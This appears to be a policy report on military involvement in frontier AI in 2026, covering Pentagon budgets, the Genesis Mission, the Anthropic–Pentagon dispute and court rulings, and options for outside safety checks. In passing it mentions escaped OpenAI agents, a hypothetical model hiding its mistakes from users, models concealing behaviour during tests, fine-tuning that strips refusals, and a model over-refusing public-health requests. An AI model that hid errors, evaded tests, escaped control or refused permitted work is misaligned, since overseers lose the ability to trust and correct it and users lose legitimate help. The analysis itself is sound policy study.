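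One security agency has also built caution into the start of research. By 2018 Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, which funds advanced research for the US intelligence agencies, had a checklist of questions to consider before launching a programme. The questions include how quickly a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the agency would regret having developed it if somebody stole it, and which outside critics' opinions the agency would respect. Few companies ask such questions so early. But the checklist covers theft, rivals and misunderstandings abroad, not whether the technology itself might act against the people who made it.

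## Is advanced AI likely to be developed by a military?

A military laboratory probably won't train the world's leading AI model from scratch in the next few years. Companies build the most capable models, and they outspend the Pentagon's AI programmes many times over. A government is more likely to gain control of a company's work through money, emergency powers or orders about who may use a model. In June 2026, one such order led Anthropic to switch off two of its most advanced models.

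### Companies and their budgets

PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the firms building the most advanced systems. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models that come close to the American ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

Nguyen, the former NSA official, writes in Nguyen and Horowitz that the United States is a leading customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The White House seems to agree. NSPM-11 directs the security agencies to speed up their purchasing to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their own staff. The agencies would have less need for faster purchasing if they had a secret model ahead of the market.

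Spending plans also suggest that companies are more likely than a military to develop advanced AI. In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast capital spending of about $650 billion for the year (Bloomberg Government, *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies*, 2026). Tom's Hardware later reported planned spending of $725 billion (*Big Tech's AI spending plans reach $725 billion*). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing, under the name AI Arsenal (Edwards, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, 2026). The companies' $725 billion total is about 25 times the Pentagon's request.

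A broader count would add two other requests. One is $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which had no funding in the previous two years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The other is $54.6 billion for a group that develops drones and autonomy software, up from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). These requests bring the total to $88.3 billion, but the companies still spend about eight times as much. Secret spending could not make up the difference either, because all the American intelligence agencies together, including their satellites and staff, received about $106 billion in fiscal 2024.

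The comparison is rough because the companies' spending also covers ordinary cloud services, and the Pentagon's figures are requests, some of which depend on a separate budget bill. More importantly, a government would not have to outspend a whole industry to build one frontier model. A one-gigawatt AI data centre is commonly estimated to cost around $50 billion including chips, so the AI Arsenal request alone would pay for more than half of one.

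A government might also have a secret AI programme. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, before American academics published it, and the agency kept the work secret until 1997. But that discovery took only a few people and very little equipment. Training a frontier model takes many chips from a few suppliers and as much electricity as a town uses, so satellite images and suppliers' accounts would probably reveal the programme. Secrecy will become easier if better algorithms keep reducing the computation that training requires.

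### What the Genesis Mission is

The closest thing to an American state AI programme is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department must connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory instruments in one platform, which it will use to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

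Despite the comparison, the order does not call for a general-purpose frontier model. A model that predicts how an alloy will behave under stress could be very valuable, but it could not write software, plan a military campaign or answer questions about law.

By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission, with over $5 billion in commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of the projects are civilian, such as finding treatments for childhood cancer and managing the power grid, but others are military. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, want to use AI agents to design, test and certify parts for conventional and nuclear weapons faster. NSPM-11 also tells the energy secretary to develop AI for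 national security missions through Genesis.

Companies do much of the work here too. Anthropic supplies AI tools and expertise, according to Executive Gov. Argonne National Laboratory is working with Nvidia and Oracle on Solstice, a computer that will have 100,000 Nvidia processors, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission*. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes Solstice as still in the early stages of development.

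The department could soon have enough hardware to train a frontier model if it wanted to. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the total speed of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10^21 operations per second, probably including machines still under construction. That figure assumes low-precision arithmetic at full speed. If a real training run achieved a tenth of that speed, it would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in about three days.

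In practice it would take longer, because the machines are at different laboratories and scientists are using them for other work. But the calculation suggests that the government lacks people more than processors. Most of the researchers who know how to turn computing power into a leading model work for companies, which pay far more than the government does. NSPM-11 is meant to help through special pay and a "strategic reserve" of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on.

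The Department of Energy has regulated its own weapons plants since the 1970s, and if it trained a general-purpose model, the Genesis order would do little to make that model safe. The order requires the platform to meet standards for classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, but does not require tests for dangerous abilities. The energy secretary must report to the president each year on computing, users, results and partnerships, but not on accidents.

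### Proposals for a state-run project

The US-China commission's 2024 recommendation was less like the Manhattan Project than its name implied. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multi-year contracting powers and money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which makes factories put those orders ahead of nearly all others. Company staff could have kept training the models, with government funding and priority for the supplies they needed.

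Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government project would build AI more capable than people by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories and cloud companies to join more or less voluntarily, without being nationalised, and to work with the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does, while a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that nobody should want a private chief executive to command it.

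His deadline has not passed. Security agencies became much more involved with AI companies in 2026, as he expected, but the companies still compete with one another and choose what to train.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous even if it were well run. China would see the huge data centre, conclude that the United States was seeking permanent dominance, and try to stop the project. It could start with spying and sabotage, and might eventually bomb the site. They thought the threat of sabotage would deter every great power from a bid for dominance, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

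The argument applies to companies as well. If Beijing believed that OpenAI was about to build a decisive weapon, it would be unlikely to spare the data centre just because it was privately owned. A state project would still be more provocative, because it would make the government's intentions clear, while a company's system could be seen as a commercial product.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the Western developers would be a mistake. Its deciding concern was power, since the leaders of a single project would have no rival with a comparable model to check them. The other effects were mixed. Merging would end the race among Western developers but might speed up the race with China, and a single project would be easier to guard but would attract more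 determined thieves.

None of these proposals has become policy, and the president's stated views make it less likely that one will soon. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Trump postponed an AI order in May 2026 because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. A government that regards its companies' lead as a national asset has a reason to leave them in charge. A war over Taiwan, or an AI accident that killed many people, could change that quickly.

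### How a government could take over a company's work

The legal power people mention most is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Pentagon already uses it about 300,000 times a year to make suppliers fill its orders before those of other customers, mostly for ordinary military parts. It could do the same for chips or data centre space.

The Defense Production Act is less useful for making a company build something new than for getting priority access to what it already supplies. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may refuse an order for an item or service it does not supply. An AI company might therefore have to give the Pentagon priority access to an existing model, but could object that it doesn't train custom models for weapons. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, but the threat did not lead to a court ruling on this point.

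The act sets stricter conditions for using its power over scarce materials. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. Advanced chips might well meet these conditions.

Neither power lets the government seize a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he needed authority from Congress. An obscure section of the military conscription law lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and a court would have to decide whether it extends to a data centre or a model's weights. The government would also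 have to pay the owners, and it could not stop the researchers from resigning.

In June 2026 the administration used a faster method, export controls. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department lifted the order on June 30.

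Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law, and a court might have rejected it. The letter did not make the models military, and Anthropic could presumably have kept training them with American staff. But officials citing national security stopped two finished civilian models in a day, without a safety law and without telling the public exactly why. This power is a strong restraint, but a government could also use it to put heavy pressure on the company for other purposes.

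### The Chinese army and Chinese companies

Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian development. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s and has chaired a commission to direct it since 2017. The strategy aims to let the army draw on civilian technology and companies draw on military research. American officials have sometimes said it requires every company to hand its technology to the army. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) argues that this is exaggerated and that the strategy is closer to an ambition than a working system.

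China's army has experience with large computers. Its National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. But the public evidence of its AI work is mostly of adapting models that others built. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. They used a version with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the best models of the time, and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce them once the researchers had the weights. Reuters later found DeepSeek's models mentioned in Chinese military procurement documents.

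There is no public evidence that the Chinese army trains frontier models itself. This absence of evidence is less informative than it would be for the United States, because China publishes much less about its defence spending and has fewer journalists free to investigate it. A Chinese company would also find it harder than an American one to refuse to help the military. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and a company that objected could not expect independent courts to protect it. The army may have little reason to build its own laboratory if it can use DeepSeek's work whenever it needs to.

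### Security agencies inside the civilian process

American security agencies now help review civilian models before release. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for secret tests of how good a model is at cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA, a Pentagon agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

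Participation is voluntary, and the relevant section states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Roll Call reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies could still come to feel they must participate. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after the order, which probably made volunteering more attractive.

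The detailed rules are confidential. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that officials had finished them on time but would not describe them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The White House had still not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

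Nolan pieced together some of the contents from people familiar with the process. The rules reportedly cover closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, although one source said neither condition was clearly defined. They seem to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, so the review comes too late to affect most of the training.

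Under one reported rule, a company must keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. This could help prevent loss of control. Civilian proposals have often neglected what companies do with unreleased models internally, and OpenAI's escaped agents showed why that is a mistake. The confidential process may therefore contain a better safeguard than some public ones. But outsiders cannot confirm that the rule exists or tell whether officials have dropped it. Representative Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

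The Commerce Department's civilian testing centre has also moved closer to the security agencies and the White House. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, partly in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

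NSPM-11 gives the agencies a role in AI development, at least in security. It asks them to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and research the companies could not do alone. A company that accepted all of this help would still own its model, but the NSA would have some influence over whom it hired and how it guarded its data centres.

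### Degrees of military origin

AI in 2026 can be developed under several arrangements that fall between purely corporate and purely military. The first premise leaves these out because it assumes that a model comes from either a company or an army, a distinction that was fair for a plutonium bomb.

| Arrangement | Who trains the model | Role of defence and security bodies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
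| Commercial model with a security review | A company | Test it shortly before release, if the company agrees | Models under the June 2026 order |
| Commercial model adapted for military use | A company, then an agency or contractor | Choose the purpose and data for the later training | ChatBIT; customised models under NSPM-11 |
| Specialised model from a national laboratory | Government scientists, often with companies | Set the goals of some projects | Weapons work in the Genesis Mission |
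| Company project under state direction | Mostly company staff | Pay for it, set priorities and control access | None yet; Aschenbrenner's forecast |
| Government frontier laboratory | Government staff or contractors | Run the whole project | None in public |

An arrangement's risk of theft depends on who guards the weights, and its risk of loss of control during training depends on who can halt the run. In the first two arrangements, that is still a company, at least until an agency begins its own training. The risk of misuse depends on who chooses the tasks and who can remove the model's refusals, and an agency that adapts a commercial model may control both.

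Laws cannot easily follow these gradations, because they have to define who the developer is. Under the FRONTIER Act, an agency that retrained a commercial model heavily enough could in principle become a developer itself, though the bill would probably not cover it, as with a Pentagon laboratory. The company that built the original model would keep its duties for that model. It is unclear whether anyone would have to test the retrained version, even though retraining might have removed the behaviour that made the original safe.

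## Who sets the limits when a military uses a civilian company's AI?

The company sets the first limits, and the military can later remove many of them. Before a sale, the company decides how to train a model, what to test and what to publish, and some effects of those decisions stay in the model after the sale. Limits that depend on a contract, or on the company monitoring use, last only while the customer accepts them. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company insisted on two such limits. By December, American courts disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful.

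### Two restrictions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and in July it signed a $200 million agreement with Anthropic that was to run for two years. The fullest public account of what followed is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The two sides disputed few of the facts.

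Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence gathering, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem at first. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work while they were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

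The bans were also weaker than the later quarrel suggests. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov and had no technical way to block a forbidden use, so it depended on the Pentagon to comply. Such contract terms still have some effect, because government lawyers read contracts and a breach could end up in court, but Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from somebody else.

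In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

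Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses by email from December to early March. The judge later described their negotiations as respectful. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. This proposal caused lasting trouble. An officer under attack would probably not want to call a supplier for permission, though Anthropic may have thought the arrangement was flexible. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond its usage policy.

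### The ultimatum

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

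On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that ban.

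On March 3, the Pentagon issued formal documents finding Anthropic to be a national security risk. They were much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

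### Elected officials or a company

The government argues on democratic grounds that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces under laws passed by Congress, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. NSPM-11 later made the same case in calmer language, describing a chain of command that runs from the democratic process, through civilian and military leaders, to the people who carry out a mission.

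This is a good argument against letting a company approve operations one at a time. An engine maker that could ground the Air Force whenever it disliked a war would have a power that no voter had given it. The argument is weaker against a limit that the company states before the sale, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The argument would be stronger again if every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, because a few executives could then block a policy that Congress had allowed.

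Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. On surveillance, he argued that the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model could assemble millions of them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The government could therefore keep a promise to obey the law and still do much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

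Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either forbidden use: mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance, since analysing purchased data can be legal. Parnell's assurance on weapons went further than Directive 3000.09 does.

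Amodei's reason for the weapons ban was that he thought current frontier models were too unreliable to select and attack targets alone, although he also thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and wrote that it had not accepted.

Anthropic has a stronger claim to decide about weapons than about privacy, because it knows how its models fail, and manufacturers ordinarily tell buyers what a product cannot safely do. Congress should decide how much privacy Americans have, and a company that decides this by contract is taking the place of legislators. But an "all lawful uses" clause doesn't leave the decision to Congress either, because in secret work the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and few outsiders can challenge them.

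### Two laws and two rulings

According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), Hegseth designated the company under two statutes, and it had to challenge each designation in a different court. A federal trial court in California heard the challenge to the designation under a 2010 procurement law written for the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

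In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The main evidence of retaliation was the government's own words, including Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

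Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. The law also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered, but its letters discussed none. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

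The government changed its technical argument during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could tamper with their next update, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it.

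Lin's answer on future versions is less convincing than the rest of her ruling. Testing may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, or that a model hides during tests. The government was right that a buyer cannot fully inspect a frontier model. But it had no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to exploit this, and the government's own conduct suggested otherwise. In April, according to news reports Lin cited, the Pentagon's National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

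The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met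 the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Some of the disagreement comes from the statutes. The 2018 law refers to the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the government did not have to treat Anthropic as an adversary. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government, after losing in California, told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were distinct actions. The California case also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempted boycott, which were harder to defend than a decision about the Pentagon's own software. But the two courts were judging the same dispute, and they differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's account of it.

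On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though. The petition was still pending in late November, and no decision seems to have become public by early December.

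For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal that ruling too.

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy from another company. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put the two bans back into a contract. The courts will decide how expensive it is to refuse the Pentagon's terms. A company that refuses normally loses only the sale. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and most companies would give way rather than risk losses that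 large.

### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It later published some of the wording, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes. The agreement bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

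OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's ban because it depends on what Pentagon policy requires, and Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to choose their own targets. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. If that is right, the clause would at least keep the 2023 rules in force for OpenAI's models even if the Pentagon later loosened the directive.

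OpenAI also negotiated practical controls. It said it would run the model in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that leaked to the press. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer. In principle, a company that runs its own filters can block a forbidden request, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. However, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's filters block anything the Pentagon wants to do.

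Less is public about the other two companies. xAI reportedly agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April on similar terms. The agreement reportedly states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and commits the company to adjusting its safety settings at the government's request.

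These agreements show that one company can do little on its own to limit how a military uses AI. Anthropic could keep Claude out of certain work only while the Pentagon was willing to accept its bans in order to use Claude. Once competitors offered models of similar quality on looser terms, the Pentagon no longer needed to accept Anthropic's bans. A legal limit would apply to every supplier, so a company would not lose business by respecting it.

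### A model that its maker cannot switch off

In June, NSPM-11 made part of the Pentagon's position general policy. It bars companies from being able to disable the military's AI systems, degrade them, prevent their use, or materially change them without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as protection for troops and criticizes the Biden administration for letting agencies become dependent on single suppliers.

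The military has a sound reason for this. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will still work the next morning. A supplier might withdraw it because of an employee protest, a foreign takeover or an unpaid bill. If the supplier had a remote off switch, hackers who broke into its systems could also use it.

However, the ban creates a safety risk. Suppose a company discovers, six months after delivery, that a model has been hiding its mistakes from the people who use it. The company could withdraw the commercial version that day, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June. But it could only warn the Pentagon about the military copy, and officials would decide whether to stop using it. They might have good reasons to continue for a while, but they would also have planned operations around the model. NSPM-11 does not require a company to report such a discovery,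 or an agency to act on it.

The ban changed very little for Claude Gov, because Anthropic already had no access to deployed models. It matters more for a model that a company runs in its own cloud, as OpenAI said it would. A company that controls its safety filters can degrade the service by tightening them. The government could approve each change in advance, or it could insist on running the filters itself. Running them itself would remove much of what OpenAI said it had negotiated.

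NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The rule also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which lets the government end the contract for its own reasons but usually requires it to pay for work already done. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

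An agency could use the termination rule against a company that resists the Pentagon's terms, but the rule's text is narrower than the January order. The published memorandum does not mention "all lawful uses", so a company that openly negotiated a usage restriction would not clearly have violated it. The policies that companies must respect also include making AI reliable, steerable and controllable, so an agency could drop a supplier that kept delivering models the agency could not control. The officials who apply the rule will determine whether it serves as a safety restraint or penalizes companies for having such restraints.

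Nguyen and Horowitz divide the Anthropic dispute into two questions: who controls a system after delivery, and what the system may lawfully do. The ban on off switches settles the first question. Congress could settle more of the second, for example by requiring a warrant for purchased data, and the company's own bans would then matter less.

### What stays with the model

Claude Gov is the best-documented case of a frontier model adapted for secret work, mainly because Anthropic had to describe it in the lawsuit. The table compares it with the commercial version. The facts come from Lin's ruling, except where the text below adds to them.

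| Restraint | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training to follow human values and intentions | Yes | Yes, with fewer refusals |
| Tests before use | By Anthropic | By Anthropic, then by the Pentagon and cloud providers |
| Published safety report | Yes | Apparently none of its own |
| Live monitoring | Can detect harmful use and sometimes block it | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
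| Usage policy | Full | Shorter, and only a contractual promise |
| Power to withdraw the model | Anthropic has it | Anthropic does not |

Limits set by training last longest because they are in the model's weights. A model that Anthropic has trained to refuse to help with a nerve agent will tend to refuse on a classified network too, with nobody from the company present. But refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov that June, it advertised that the models refused less often when handling classified material.

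A customer with access to a model's weights might be able to remove its restraints without the company's help. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that further training on as few as ten harmful examples could undo much of a commercial model's tendency to refuse. It isn't public whether the Pentagon's contracts let it retrain the models it buys. The government's fear of hidden moral judgements gives it a reason to want to. A company could reduce that fear by giving buyers a list, before they sign, of what it has trained the model to refuse.

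The Pentagon has good reason to keep some trained behaviours. Refusals restrict a military customer, but training a model to be honest with its operators and to follow their intentions helps that customer. Civilian training should therefore protect a defence programme against loss of control better than it protects the public against misuse by the government. The main danger to this protection is that an agency retraining a model to be more useful in combat could accidentally damage its honesty without noticing, unless it repeats the tests.

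A company's test results and published safety reports remain on record after somebody changes a model, but they describe a particular version and become less informative with each change. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but it seems to have published no separate report on the results.

Military use can also add a restraint. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate the intended work. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Few commercial customers check so carefully. But the Pentagon is mostly interested in whether the model does the job, and the results are not public.

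Outsiders know about the missing monitoring and the shorter usage policy largely because negotiations failed and Anthropic sued. If Amodei and Michael had signed the agreement that was "very close" on March 4, much of this would probably have stayed private, as similar details have for Google and xAI.

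## How could a defence programme be brought under outside safety checks?

Congress has several ways to put a defence programme under outside checks. The bills it considered in 2026 mostly regulate how the Pentagon uses AI or what its suppliers must report. None of the main bills would let an outsider halt the training of a general-purpose model in a government laboratory. The table compares five options.

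| Option | Authority | Who can see | Who can stop the programme | In an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower exemptions in civilian law | Statute | A civilian regulator, if its staff have clearances | The regulator, unless the president overrules it | The president would probably have a waiver |
| Independent board with clearances | Statute | The board, while the Pentagon cooperates | Depends on where Congress puts the board | Empty seats or dismissals could disable it |
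| Cleared outside evaluators | Usually a contract | Technical experts, by invitation | Nobody outside | The Pentagon can end the contract |
| Conditions on funding | Congress's control of money | Committees, through the reports they demand | Congress, before the money is spent | Secret or emergency funds may get round it |
| Duties on contractors | Statute and contract | The Pentagon, then committees | The Pentagon, by refusing the model | Reports could continue |

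### Two Senate bills that are easy to confuse

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) in the U.S. Senate on June 2, 2026, without co-sponsors. A separate bipartisan bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, appeared in October, proposed by Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Gillibrand promoted it with almost the same sentence that NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* had quoted about the first bill.

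S. 4656 is broader and would require an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to give written approval for "high-consequence" uses of AI, including cyber operations against outside systems and software that recommends targets. The approving official would check that the Pentagon had tested the system, recorded its known failures and planned what to do if it broke down. The armed services committees would get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category. In "extraordinary circumstances" the notice could come up to 48 hours after the deployment, too late for Congress to prevent it.

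These approvals apply only to "operational deployment", which excludes testing and experiments in a controlled environment. A Pentagon laboratory could therefore train and study a frontier model without them.

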